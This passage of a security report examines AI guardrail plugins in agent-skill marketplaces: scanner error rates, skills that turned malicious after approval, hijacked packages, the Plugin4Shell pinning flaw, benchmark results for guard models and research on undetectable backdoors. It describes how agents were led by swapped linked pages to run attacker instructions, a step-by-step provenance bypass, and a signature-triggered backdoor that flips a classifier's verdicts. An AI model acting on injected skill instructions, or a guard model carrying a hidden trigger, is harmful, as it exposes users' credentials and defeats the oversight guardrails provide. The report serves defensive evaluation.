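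False-positive rates from a test may not hold in a real store either. Wang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in their benchmark. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the seven stores, but it raised only 220. Its precision fell from 95% in the benchmark, where half the skills were malicious, to 65% in the stores, where malicious skills were much rarer. The drop would have been much larger at the benchmark's false-positive rate. One possible reason for the lower rate in the stores is that the benchmark's harmless skills were popular ones from ClawHub, which may do more than the average skill and so look riskier.

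SkillSpector, by contrast, flags many skills that aren't malicious. In Yang and colleagues' test, it flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills, depending on the language model, but it recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. If 1% of those skills are malicious, at least 97% of these recommendations are about skills that aren't malicious. Some may still be useful warnings about risky skills from honest developers, but at that rate a user who took "do not install" to mean "this is malware" would nearly always be wrong.

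### How guardrails look to a scanner

None of these studies reports how often scanners flag guardrails. The causes of false alarms suggest that it happens more often than with other plugins, though this is an inference and not a measurement. A guardrail has several features that scanners associate with attacks:

- It reads every message, including any passwords or personal data that users type in. Scanners look for access to sensitive data, which led to more false alarms than anything else.
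- It often sends the text, along with an API key, to an outside server. Some of skillscan-security's rules look specifically for a skill that reads secrets and also connects to the network.
- It may contain sample attacks, either as patterns to match or as test cases, and these can trigger rules that search for attack phrases.

Etteib and colleagues' results partly support this. Their detector raised 27 confirmed false alarms. Defensive skills that warned users about malware triggered several of them, and test files for secret scanners, which contained fake passwords, triggered others. Holzbauer and colleagues seem to have expected this problem, since they did not count a repository as suspicious if they had classified it as a security tool.

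That exemption is sensible for legitimate tools, but it would also help an attacker who disguised malware as a guardrail. Some ClawHavoc skills used a similar disguise, posing as security scanners. Trail of Bits found that a skill's own explanations can sway scanners. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program, a technique that malware also uses. Cisco's scanner gave the script only low and medium ratings, apparently because the script explains that it works around a technical restriction. That explanation was true, but a scanner that reads only a skill's files often can't check such claims.

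Guardrails don't always trigger false alarms. One skill on skills.sh shows developers how to filter an AI model's inputs and outputs, and contains patterns for detecting prompt injection and personal data. Gen Digital's scanner rated it "SAFE" and classified all the patterns as defensive (Gen Agent Trust Hub, *input-output-guardrails*, 2026). The scanner also treated the skill's handling of untrusted text as consistent with its purpose, much as ClawHub did with Guardrail Bridge.

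This is a single example, and a fairly easy one. According to the audit, the skill's code can't send data over the network, whereas many commercial guardrails need both sensitive data and an outside server.

The "SAFE" rating also doesn't show whether the filters work. Neither do any of the measurements above, because the researchers asked only whether a skill was malicious. Yang and colleagues sorted real skills by their author's intent and the harm they could do. Under that scheme, a guardrail built in good faith to stop attacks would normally count as harmless even if it stopped none, and a scanner that approved it would be marked correct.

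The audited skill includes a script that tests guardrails and writes the results to a report. Gen Agent Trust Hub mentions the script only for its ability to read and write files.

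## Changes made after a plugin is approved

A scanner's verdict, right or wrong, applies to the files that it read on a particular day. People may keep a guardrail installed for years, and in that time their protection can change in four ways:

- The author publishes a bad update, which may be malicious or just worse than the old version.
- An attacker gains the author's publishing rights and releases an update in the author's name.
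- The package fetches a web page, script or list when it runs, and someone replaces what it fetches.
- The vendor changes a remote service that the package relies on, while the package stays the same.

Bad updates and hijacked accounts result in new versions, so a store that checks every version at least has a chance to find the problem. Swapped content and changes to a remote service don't create a new version, so the store has nothing new to check.

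### Skills that turned malicious later

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported that attackers were stealing credentials through skills.sh, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud and database credentials and similar files, and to send them out with details about the machine. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That number counts installations, not people, and Zenity couldn't say how many victims there were.

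A reviewer who read one of these skills early on would have found nothing wrong except the imitated name. Because skills.sh lists skills that stay in their authors' GitHub repositories, an author can change a skill without submitting anything to the store. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, which pass any scan for malicious content. Attackers seemed to be reserving the package names for later.

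The cloud company Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills Zenity had identified, but copies on users' machines remained dangerous until users deleted them. Google, by contrast, can disable a malicious extension in every browser that has it.

### Hijacked security products

In December 2024 an attacker hijacked the Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, a company whose software stops confidential data from leaving its customers' networks. About 400,000 people had the extension. According to Cyberhaven, a phishing email that posed as a warning from the Chrome Web Store led an employee to authorise an outside application, which let the attacker publish new versions. The attacker didn't need the employee's password, and two-step login didn't help because the employee never received a prompt. Google's usual review approved the malicious version, which stayed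 available for about 25 hours over Christmas. It could steal cookies, and it seems to have mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts.

The attack was probably harder to spot because a data-protection extension already has to read the pages a user visits and report to a server. A malicious version can send what it reads to an attacker without requesting any new permission, which would have been a warning sign to users and reviewers. Google's reviewers may also look more closely at new developers and extensions, and this company and its product were both established.

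On 11 May 2026, an attacker did something similar to Guardrails AI, an open-source Python framework for adding guardrails to AI applications. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time, the attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, according to *CVE-2026-45758* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The release was part of a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals credentials, uses them to spread to every other package it can reach, and tries to stay on the infected machine (OSV, *MAL-2026-3607*, 2026). The security company Gurucul cites the project's explanation that the attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub access token to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories.

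Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The maintainers' advisory, CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026), told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential on it. The maintainers also cancelled all API keys for Guardrails Hub, their store of ready-made checks. During the quarantine, users had to get the clean version from GitHub instead of PyPI, which made the guardrail harder to install even for people who had never installed the bad release.

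The maintainers saw no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure and no evidence that user data had left through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, since malware that steals credentials normally sends them to a server the attacker controls.

PyPI doesn't review packages before publication, so the malicious release of Guardrails AI 0.10.1 wasn't a failure of vetting. It matters to stores because plugins depend on packages from registries like PyPI. If a plugin on Dify had accepted any recent version of Guardrails AI, a fresh installation on the evening of the release could have brought in 0.10.1 even though the plugin hadn't changed. Dify's rule that authors pin their dependencies tightly reduces this risk, and n8n's ban on external dependencies removes it. Looking up dependencies in OSV, as Dify's validator does, might not have helped in time, because OSV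 published its entry on the malicious version nearly five hours after the release.

Attackers can also take over the repository behind a skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents were vulnerable to its "SkillJacking" technique or had already been taken over through it, though its summary calls them all hijacked. Both counts are AIR's own, and AIR is a security company that sells protection against such attacks.

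### Content that changes behind a link

AIR also ran an experiment with a skill of its own, which it published in June 2026. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page after a short interview about the user's brand. It relied on Google Stitch, a real Google product, for the design work. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file on GitHub and found no malicious line in it. The instructions told the agent to treat the linked documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever was missing, and not bother the user with installation details.

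Those are sensible instructions for a new tool that changes often. The only problem was that the documentation's address belonged to AIR, not Google. After the skill passed the checks, AIR replaced the linked page, and agents that followed the skill's instructions then carried out those on the new page.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advert and says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that number. The replacement page was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. Hoppe independently confirmed that a popular marketplace had accepted the skill and that the file was still online in September.

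A careful reviewer could have caught this one by checking whether the address belonged to Google. But a skill that follows instructions from a genuine documentation page also depends on that page staying safe, and a scan of the skill can't cover later changes to the page.

A guardrail plugin might also download an updated list of attack phrases every day, to protect users against new attacks without requiring a reinstall. Anyone who controls that list could empty it, and the plugin would keep running but approve everything.

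When a user installed a check from Guardrails Hub, versions of Guardrails AI up to 0.6.7 fetched a manifest from the Hub and ran a script that the manifest named (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026)). OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Reviewing the framework's code would not have shown what the script did, because the script came from elsewhere during installation.

### Scanning again

OpenClaw rescans every active skill on ClawHub daily. This is most useful when the scanner has new information about threats. For example, once researchers have identified a server that attackers use, a rescan can find older skills that connect to it.

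Rescanning does much less against swapped content. AIR's file was the same before and after the swap, so a scanner that reads only the file would find nothing new. A scanner could also follow the links, but an attacker could show it a different page from the one that agents receive. An attacker could also change a page for two hours and then restore it, and a scanner that visits once a day would have a one in twelve chance of visiting during that time.

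Dify's plan to grade each version separately addresses a different weakness, which is that users may keep trusting a verdict after the code has changed. "Unscanned" would have been the right label for the hijacked Guardrails AI release in its first minutes, but the label only helps users who check it before they install or update.

Scans of new versions also have the same miss rates as scans of new submissions. An attacker who takes over a respected author's account starts with that author's good record, which could count in the attacker's favour when ClawHub's model decides on a label.

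### Comparing versions

A reviewer can also compare the new version with the old one. If an update adds 40 lines of code to a guardrail's 5,000, the reviewer can read those 40 closely. In a hijacked release, the new lines may include the address of a server that the plugin has never contacted. If the author has declared the plugin's domains to Dify, the reviewer could easily notice a new one in the list without reading any code.

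In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) built a detector for Chrome extensions that become malicious through an update. They started with extensions whose user ratings suggested that something had gone wrong and located the code that an update had added to make each one malicious. They described each change by the browser functions it misused, then searched 922,684 extension versions, collected over six years, for similar changes that neither users nor Google had flagged. They found 143 malicious extensions, in 21 groups.

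The method depends on users noticing the first few cases and complaining. That works for extensions that insert adverts or take over the search page, but users rarely notice data theft. Hsu and colleagues later found that, among rated extensions, malicious ones scored almost as well as harmless ones. The comparison would also have found nothing in AIR's experiment, because there was no difference between the versions. The 2026 tests of skill scanners don't show how well a comparison would work for agent plugins, because they treated each skill as a single package.

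A very small change can reduce the protection a guardrail provides. Raising one number in a settings file can let many more attacks through, and so can changing what happens when the provider doesn't answer. A reviewer who compares versions will see the change but approve it unless someone has asked whether the guardrail still works.

### Provenance

n8n's provenance requirement blocks one kind of takeover. Suppose an attacker steals an author's npm password and uploads a package from their own computer, as attackers could do with a stolen account like the one at LottieFiles. The attacker can't produce a valid statement that the package came from the author's repository, so a store that insists on one can reject the upload.

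The attack on TanStack, a popular set of open-source tools for building web applications, got around this protection in May 2026. SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for provenance, explains how it worked:

1. The attacker planted code in a cache, a store of saved files that TanStack's automated build process reuses.
2. When a release job ran, the planted code ran with it and searched the memory of the build machine.
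3. There it found a temporary token that identifies the project to npm. Having this token means that the author doesn't need to keep a permanent password on the build machine.
4. The code used the token to publish to npm directly, which bypassed the conditions that TanStack had set for a release.

The result was 84 malicious packages with valid provenance statements, which named the correct repository, build job and branch. The statements were accurate because the packages had come out of TanStack's build process. TanStack marked the malicious versions as deprecated within the hour and later removed them with npm's help, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

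A provenance statement shows where an update came from but not what it does. A malicious update from the plugin's own author gets a valid statement, and so does an honest author's guardrail that catches nothing. The attacker in the Guardrails AI case could start jobs in the project's own repositories, and that kind of access may be enough to get a valid statement too.

### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

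The hijacked release did not affect anyone who had pinned Guardrails AI to version 0.10.0. Without a pin, people can receive new code that nobody in their organisation has looked at. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment. In the command-line version of Copilot, plugins from the built-in marketplace update automatically at the start of each session unless the user turns this off, and users can turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces (GitHub).

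Pinning can also keep a bad version in place. Anyone who had pinned 0.10.1 during those two hours would have kept the malware until they changed the pin, so organisations that pin versions need someone to follow security warnings and change the pin when necessary.

For plugins in Git repositories, a pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Copilot's documentation recommends such pins because they make an installation "immune" to later changes in the repository's branches. In September 2026 AIR showed that this was not always true. It disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four widely used coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

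The agents asked Git, the version-control system, for the pinned commit and installed what they received without checking that it was the right one. AIR found that a repository's owner could arrange for Git to supply different code, which the agent would install while still reporting that it had installed the pinned version. The plugin would run with all the user's permissions, and the user wouldn't have to click on anything. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the code it received with the pin and stops if they differ.

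Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that the attacker has to control the plugin's repository. The attacker could be a dishonest author, a new owner, or someone using a maintainer's stolen account. A pin is supposed to protect users from these people, so the flaw removed the protection in the cases where users needed it. Even if a store had reviewed the plugin properly and pinned the reviewed commit, users could still have received different code.

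AIR argues that no store can fully solve this, because the agent on the user's machine decides what the pin refers to. A store could accept only repositories on hosts that refuse the misleading branch names, which in practice means GitHub. That would stop the main form of the attack, but not the variant that works on Gemini CLI. Because GitHub refuses those names, plugins hosted there were probably less exposed than AIR's headline of "millions of agents affected" implies. AIR runs its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected.

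Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September 2026:

| Agent | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released in June. The release notes don't mention the fix. |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes names the new check. AIR confirmed the fix in August. |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a check in the list of changes. |
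| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it and has moved consumer users to another tool. |

As of 18 September, the flaw had no entry number in the public vulnerability catalogue, and none of the four vendors had published a warning about it. A company that uses release notes to decide when to update would have had no particular reason to install the fixed version of Claude Code.

A pin therefore protects users only if the program that installs the plugin checks what it received. n8n's installation code looks up a stored checksum for each verified package, which is sound as long as the code also compares that checksum with the download's. Teams that keep their own list of approved plugins can do the same check by comparing a fingerprint of the installed files with one from the copy they reviewed.

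### Guard models on a vendor's server

Even a working pin covers only the files on the user's machine. Many guardrail plugins are short programs that send each message to a vendor and act on the answer. The vendor can replace the guard model, retrain it or change its settings at any time. The plugin keeps the same version number, checksum and provenance statement, and the store has no new package to review.

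OpenAI's moderation service scores text for harmful content. In its documentation, OpenAI has warned developers that it intends to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and that rules they have built on the scores may need recalibrating. Most other changes of this kind are hard for outsiders to document because nothing public changes when they happen.

A change of threshold is the simplest example. Guard models commonly give each message a score, and the service blocks every message above a certain cut-off. Take the guardrail from the start of this report, which checks 1,000 messages of which 20 are attacks. Suppose that customers complain about false alarms, and the vendor raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8:

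| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Ordinary messages blocked, out of 980 | 49 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 27% | 55% |

Eight attacks now get through instead of two. Users see only that the guardrail interrupts them less, and many will think it has improved. The vendor may not have done anything wrong, since some customers would prefer the new setting. But a user who chose the plugin for its 90% recall no longer gets it and has no way of knowing.

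The vendor can also start keeping messages for longer, or training its models on them, without changing the plugin's code. Dify distinguishes plugins that run entirely on the user's machine, plugins that connect to a service with the customer's own account, and plugins that use a service Dify provides. For plugins that send data out, it wants stores to show users which domains receive the data, how long the vendor keeps it, whether the vendor may train on it, and a history of important changes. That history would be the closest thing to a version number for a remote service, but it depends on the vendor reporting its own changes.

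Remote changes also let a vendor respond to a new type of attack within a day by updating its model for every customer at once. A plugin that contains its own guard model needs a new release for this, and n8n's reviews, for example, can take up to four weeks. Users who want a pin to cover the guard model can run the model on their own machines and check its file like any other, but then they have to install improvements themselves.

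Vendors could give each model a version number and let customers stay on one. This would protect against well-meant upgrades, but customers couldn't verify that the vendor was still running the version they chose. With Plugin4Shell, the agent could have compared the installed code with the pin, whereas a customer of a remote service never receives the model to check it.

Customers could monitor the service by sending it the same private set of messages every week, including some attacks, and recording the results. They would see small changes if the service returns scores, but not if it returns only verdicts. For example, a message whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 is still above a cut-off of 0.8, so its verdict stays the same. Some guard models give slightly different answers to the same message, so customers would first need to send the set several times to learn how much variation is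 normal. A store could run the same test on every guardrail it lists, without access to the vendors' servers. The test messages would have to stay secret, because a vendor that recognised them could keep answering them well while the rest of its service got worse.

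## Whether a review can show that a guardrail works

Sending test messages to a guardrail measures how many attacks it stops, which reading its code can't do. But the result is hard to interpret unless the author has said what the guardrail should stop, and many authors don't. OpenGuardrails, for example, makes two claims that no experiment could disprove. Its Dify Marketplace listing promises "precise detection" without giving an error rate, and on GitHub it advertises its n8n node with "SOTA [state-of-the-art] performance".

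### What a testable claim contains

A claim is testable if a stranger could run an experiment that might contradict it. For a guardrail, the author has to state at least five things:

- The kind of input. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, caught 97% of openly harmful requests but only 27% of indirect injections, which hide instructions in a document or web page that the AI reads.
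- The language. Guardrails do worse outside English, according to research that Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites. n8n requires English documentation for verified nodes but doesn't ask which languages a guardrail covers.
- The threshold or setting. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category for doubtful text. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found that the model caught 94.9% of harmful requests when they counted that category as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't.
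- The false-positive rate at the same setting.
- The version. Waibl and colleagues also used general language models as guard models. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and the older GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%, though the newer model raised fewer false alarms.

A complete claim might read, "Version 2.1, at its default setting, catches 95% of English jailbreak prompts and blocks 1% of ordinary customer-service messages." NeuralTrust comes fairly close, reporting 92% jailbreak detection at a 2.3% false-positive rate and saying that it tested in nine languages.

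### What 300 test messages can show

Suppose a tester sends 300 attacks to a guardrail and it catches 285, or 95%. Another 300 attacks from the same source would probably give a slightly different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. One common method is the Wilson interval. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

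(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a plugin catches 285 of 300 test attacks, or 95%, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 92% to 97%. A competitor that caught 279 of another 300 attacks, or 93%, could easily be just as good. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attacks.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If a guardrail's true miss rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching 300 attacks in a row. A tester who sees no misses in 300 attacks can therefore rule out miss rates much above 1%, but not a rate of 1% or less. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives roughly the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible.

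The same calculation applies to false alarms. Several systems flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues used, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to 1.3%. This is slightly wider than the approximation suggests because it allows for error in both directions. At a rate of 1.3%, a service that handles 100,000 harmless messages a day would raise 1,300 false alarms. Lowering the upper limit to about 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

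The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. One collection that Waibl and colleagues used has 9,069 prompts, all made by rewording or disguising 11 requests. Only one of those requests is harmless, so even thousands of prompts are weak evidence of how a guardrail treats harmless messages in general. The researchers widened their intervals for detection to allow for this dependence, and warn that their intervals for false alarms are too narrow.

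Most importantly, an interval accounts only for chance in which messages were sampled, so it applies only to messages like the ones in the test. If the test contained only English role-play jailbreaks, the 92% to 97% interval doesn't apply to instructions hidden in a French invoice.

### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Waibl and colleagues ran the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. They tested dedicated guard models and also general language models, which they asked to judge whether a text was harmful. They ran the test of harmful requests five times, using 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The jailbreak test used 19,049 prompts, combining requests disguised with 13 techniques, including role-play, encoded text and rare languages, with prompts from other collections. The prompt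 injections came from two public collections.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, compared existing guard models with his own detector on 105,000 prompts he assembled from 18 collections. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) covers several commercial products.

| Guardrail | Input | Bad prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
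| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Lakera Guard | Harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | Harmful requests | 70.4% | 2.0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Harmful requests | 18.3% | 0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | Waibl and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Jailbreaks | 72.7% | 58.5% | Waibl and colleagues |
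| Lakera Guard | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | Waibl and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 0.4% | Fomin |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Indirect injections | 37.3% | 0.4% | Fomin |
| Lakera Guard | The paper's own test prompts | 50.1% | 5.7% | *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* |
| Azure Prompt Shield | The paper's own test prompts | 36.4% | 6.6% | *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* |

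On openly harmful requests, the best dedicated guard models matched the best general language models, with hardly any false alarms, and guard models typically ran about five times as fast. PIGuard caught over 90% of prompt injections and almost never flagged a harmless prompt. But both injection collections had been public since 2024 or earlier, so developers could have trained on them.

Lakera Guard's recall on injections was slightly higher than PIGuard's, but it raised far more false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 20 attacks, Lakera Guard would catch 19 attacks and wrongly flag about 141 ordinary messages, for a precision of 12%. PIGuard would catch 18 and wrongly flag three, for a precision of 86%.

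The 81.9% false-positive rate on jailbreaks depends on how Waibl and colleagues labeled the messages. They wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak language and counted them as harmless. Lakera could reply that a jailbreak detector should block a message that tries to talk a model out of its rules, even if the request itself is harmless. A company could reasonably see these blocks as errors if it wants to stop harm, or as correct if it wants to stop manipulation.

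A store that published one number for Lakera Guard or ShieldGemma would mislead many of its users, because both products' results vary between tests. Lakera Guard's recall was 95% in one test and 50% in another. When the testers in the second test put the application's own instructions in front of each prompt, recall rose to 71% and the false-positive rate rose to 14%. ShieldGemma varied even more. The 2B model let most harmful requests through and flagged nothing harmless, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, found that ShieldGemma models blocked a great deal of safe content.

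Averages can also hide gaps in what a guardrail catches. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on text drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, and 17 caught less than half of it. OpenAI's moderation service caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about scams, manipulation and misinformation.

Harmless messages that look like attacks cause many of the false alarms. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls this "pseudo-harm" and describes it as underexplored. Unit 42 compared the guardrails of several platforms and found that input filters often blocked ordinary code-review requests, while output filters raised few false alarms. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), guardrails that use a language model generally catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

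Guardrails also do some jobs outside their specialty better than others. *SoK* (2025) tested 203 prompt injections on guardrails that use language models to detect jailbreaks. The guardrails caught only a modest share, but none of the injections made them abandon their checks and produce arbitrary text. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test by Mozilla.ai, found that some open guard models showed promise against injections but had serious gaps in checking the actions agents take through tools.

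### Unfamiliar attacks

Most developers test a detector on prompts held back at random from its own training collection. This practice hid the weaknesses of the browser-extension classifiers. Fomin measured how much it inflates a detector's scores by training on all but one collection of prompts, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each collection.

He scored the results by AUC, which is 1 if the detector ranks every attack above every harmless message and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A detector built on Meta's Llama 3.1 language model scored 0.996 under the usual test and 0.912 on collections left out of its training. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. On a collection named Mosscap, the detector classified 99.5% of the prompts correctly after training on others from the same collection, and 79.4% after training without it.

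Part of the problem may be that detectors learn to recognise a message's source. If every email in the training data is harmless, looking like an email becomes a good sign that a message is safe. Fomin's classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. He doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain the whole drop, because removing the most obvious ones barely changed the scores. He built the detectors himself, so the size of the drop may differ for commercial products.

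Young tested ten finished guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, which had the highest overall accuracy, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points, too small to explain the gap.

The mix of harmless and harmful prompts exaggerates the drop for some models. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a model that approves nearly everything scores much better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51% to 25%, but it caught only 22% of harmful prompts overall, so its drop probably reflects the mix rather than a weakness against new attacks. The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

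The second feature is which prompts Young counted as harmful. One of his new prompts comes from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access the vendor database. An honest supplier might write the same thing, and a guardrail that blocked it would annoy real customers. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the result.

NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model and one of IBM's Granite models answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively, which is worse than missing an attack. A reviewer would not find this fault by reading the code of a plugin that calls either model.

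*GuardNet* (2026) reports the largest drop. A detector from ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 prompts from another benchmark. The paper treats this as evidence that the detector had memorised the public data. A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, while the second benchmark consists of plain requests, harmful and harmless. Fomin found that the same company's detector also caught none of the openly harmful requests in his collection. If so, the test did not match the detector's claimed purpose, a problem an author could prevent by stating the kind of input the detector is meant to check.

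All of these tests use fixed lists of prompts, but an adaptive attacker does much better. Fomin cites work in which researchers adjusted their attacks to each of twelve defences and got past all of them.

### The vendors' own results

Vendors argue that guardrails work well when the test resembles what customers send, and they cite their own test results. NeuralTrust reports catching 99.8% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also says that its jailbreak detector beats Amazon's guardrails by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's by 59, at matched false-positive rates. Alice, a competitor, tested six detectors in 13 languages and reports that its own had a precision of 0.890, an F1 score of 0.857 and a false-positive rate of 5.4%. The precision and F1 score imply a recall of about 83%.

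Each company's product came out ahead in its own test. According to Waibl and colleagues, Guardrails AI's products also lead most categories in the company's AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems. This can happen without cheating, because a vendor naturally tests for the problems it has worked on, with examples like the ones it trained on. Fomin's results show how much that alone can help.

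Some vendors take precautions when testing their guardrails. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its developers set aside one set of Russian prompt injections until the final model was ready, and checked for overlap between their training data and the tests. During development, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as fascism and the history of fascism, so that a guardrail reacting only to the topic would do badly. The paper also reports a test in which only 6.5% of the 945 model replies were harmful, so 15 extra false alarms and one extra miss cut precision from 69% to 57%.

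The independent results support the vendors' claim that guard models can be accurate, fast and cheap on well-defined kinds of harm. The results don't show that a vendor's figures hold for other kinds of input. If a store reprinted those figures beside its own label, it would look as if the store had checked them.

### Faults that testing can't find

A guardrail with excellent error rates could still contain a deliberate fault. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can build a classifier with a hidden way to change its verdicts, called a backdoor, which practical testing will not find. Their main example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The construction uses digital signatures and works roughly like this:

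1. The developer creates two keys. The secret key produces signatures, and the public key checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in any feasible amount of time.
2. The developer adds a component to the finished classifier that reads part of each input as a possible signature and checks it with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the component changes the verdict. For every other input, the classifier answers as it did before.
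4. Someone with the secret key can make a small change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that it contains a valid signature and the bank approves it.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for every training procedure, a classifier can be given a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to notice any difference from the original classifier. Seeing examples of doctored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but much of modern cryptography rests on it.

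The result is weaker against a tester who has the model's files, because they might notice the added component, although they still couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the complete model, but only for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer of random features. The proofs for these backdoors need further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Anyone who sees one doctored input can also use the backdoor themselves.

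Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the stronger result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* to any neural network that the developer scrambles before release with a cryptographic method that hides how the network works without changing its behaviour. They also extended it to language models, if the attacker can hide a signal inside ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

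Neither paper builds a backdoor into a guard model. A guard model is a classifier, so the signature method should carry over in principle, but that is an inference. The proofs for ordinary classifiers use numeric inputs that an attacker can change slightly. A guard model's input is text, so the attacker would have to add a string of odd characters, which another filter might notice, or hide the signature in the choice of words.

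*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only tamper with a model by adding mislabelled examples to its training data. It proves that a backdoor planted this way can't be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The training process has to learn the trigger from the examples, so a defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. Tests on four language models were consistent with the proof. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger was easy to learn, and both failed when it was hard.

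This helps an honest vendor whose training data someone has tampered with, but it doesn't help a store much against a dishonest vendor, who can write whatever they like into the model. The store would also need examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover backdoors that rely on a remote service.

n8n's limits on verified nodes leave little room for a guard model inside the node, so guardrails there probably run as remote services in the normal case, though this is inferred from the rules and not from a count of nodes. The vendor of a remote service could hide a backdoor without any cryptography. A single line on its server could approve every message that contains a certain string of 12 random letters and digits, and a reviewer would have about 3 × 10²¹ possible strings to try.

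Researchers are working on partial remedies. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes auditing text classifiers without access to the model's files, but recommends using the results to decide what a person should review rather than as verdicts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the noise is larger than the attacker's change.

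A backdoor that only a secret trigger activates barely changes a guardrail's measured error rates, because ordinary messages never set it off. A test can therefore accurately measure how the guardrail performs against everyone except the people who know the trigger.

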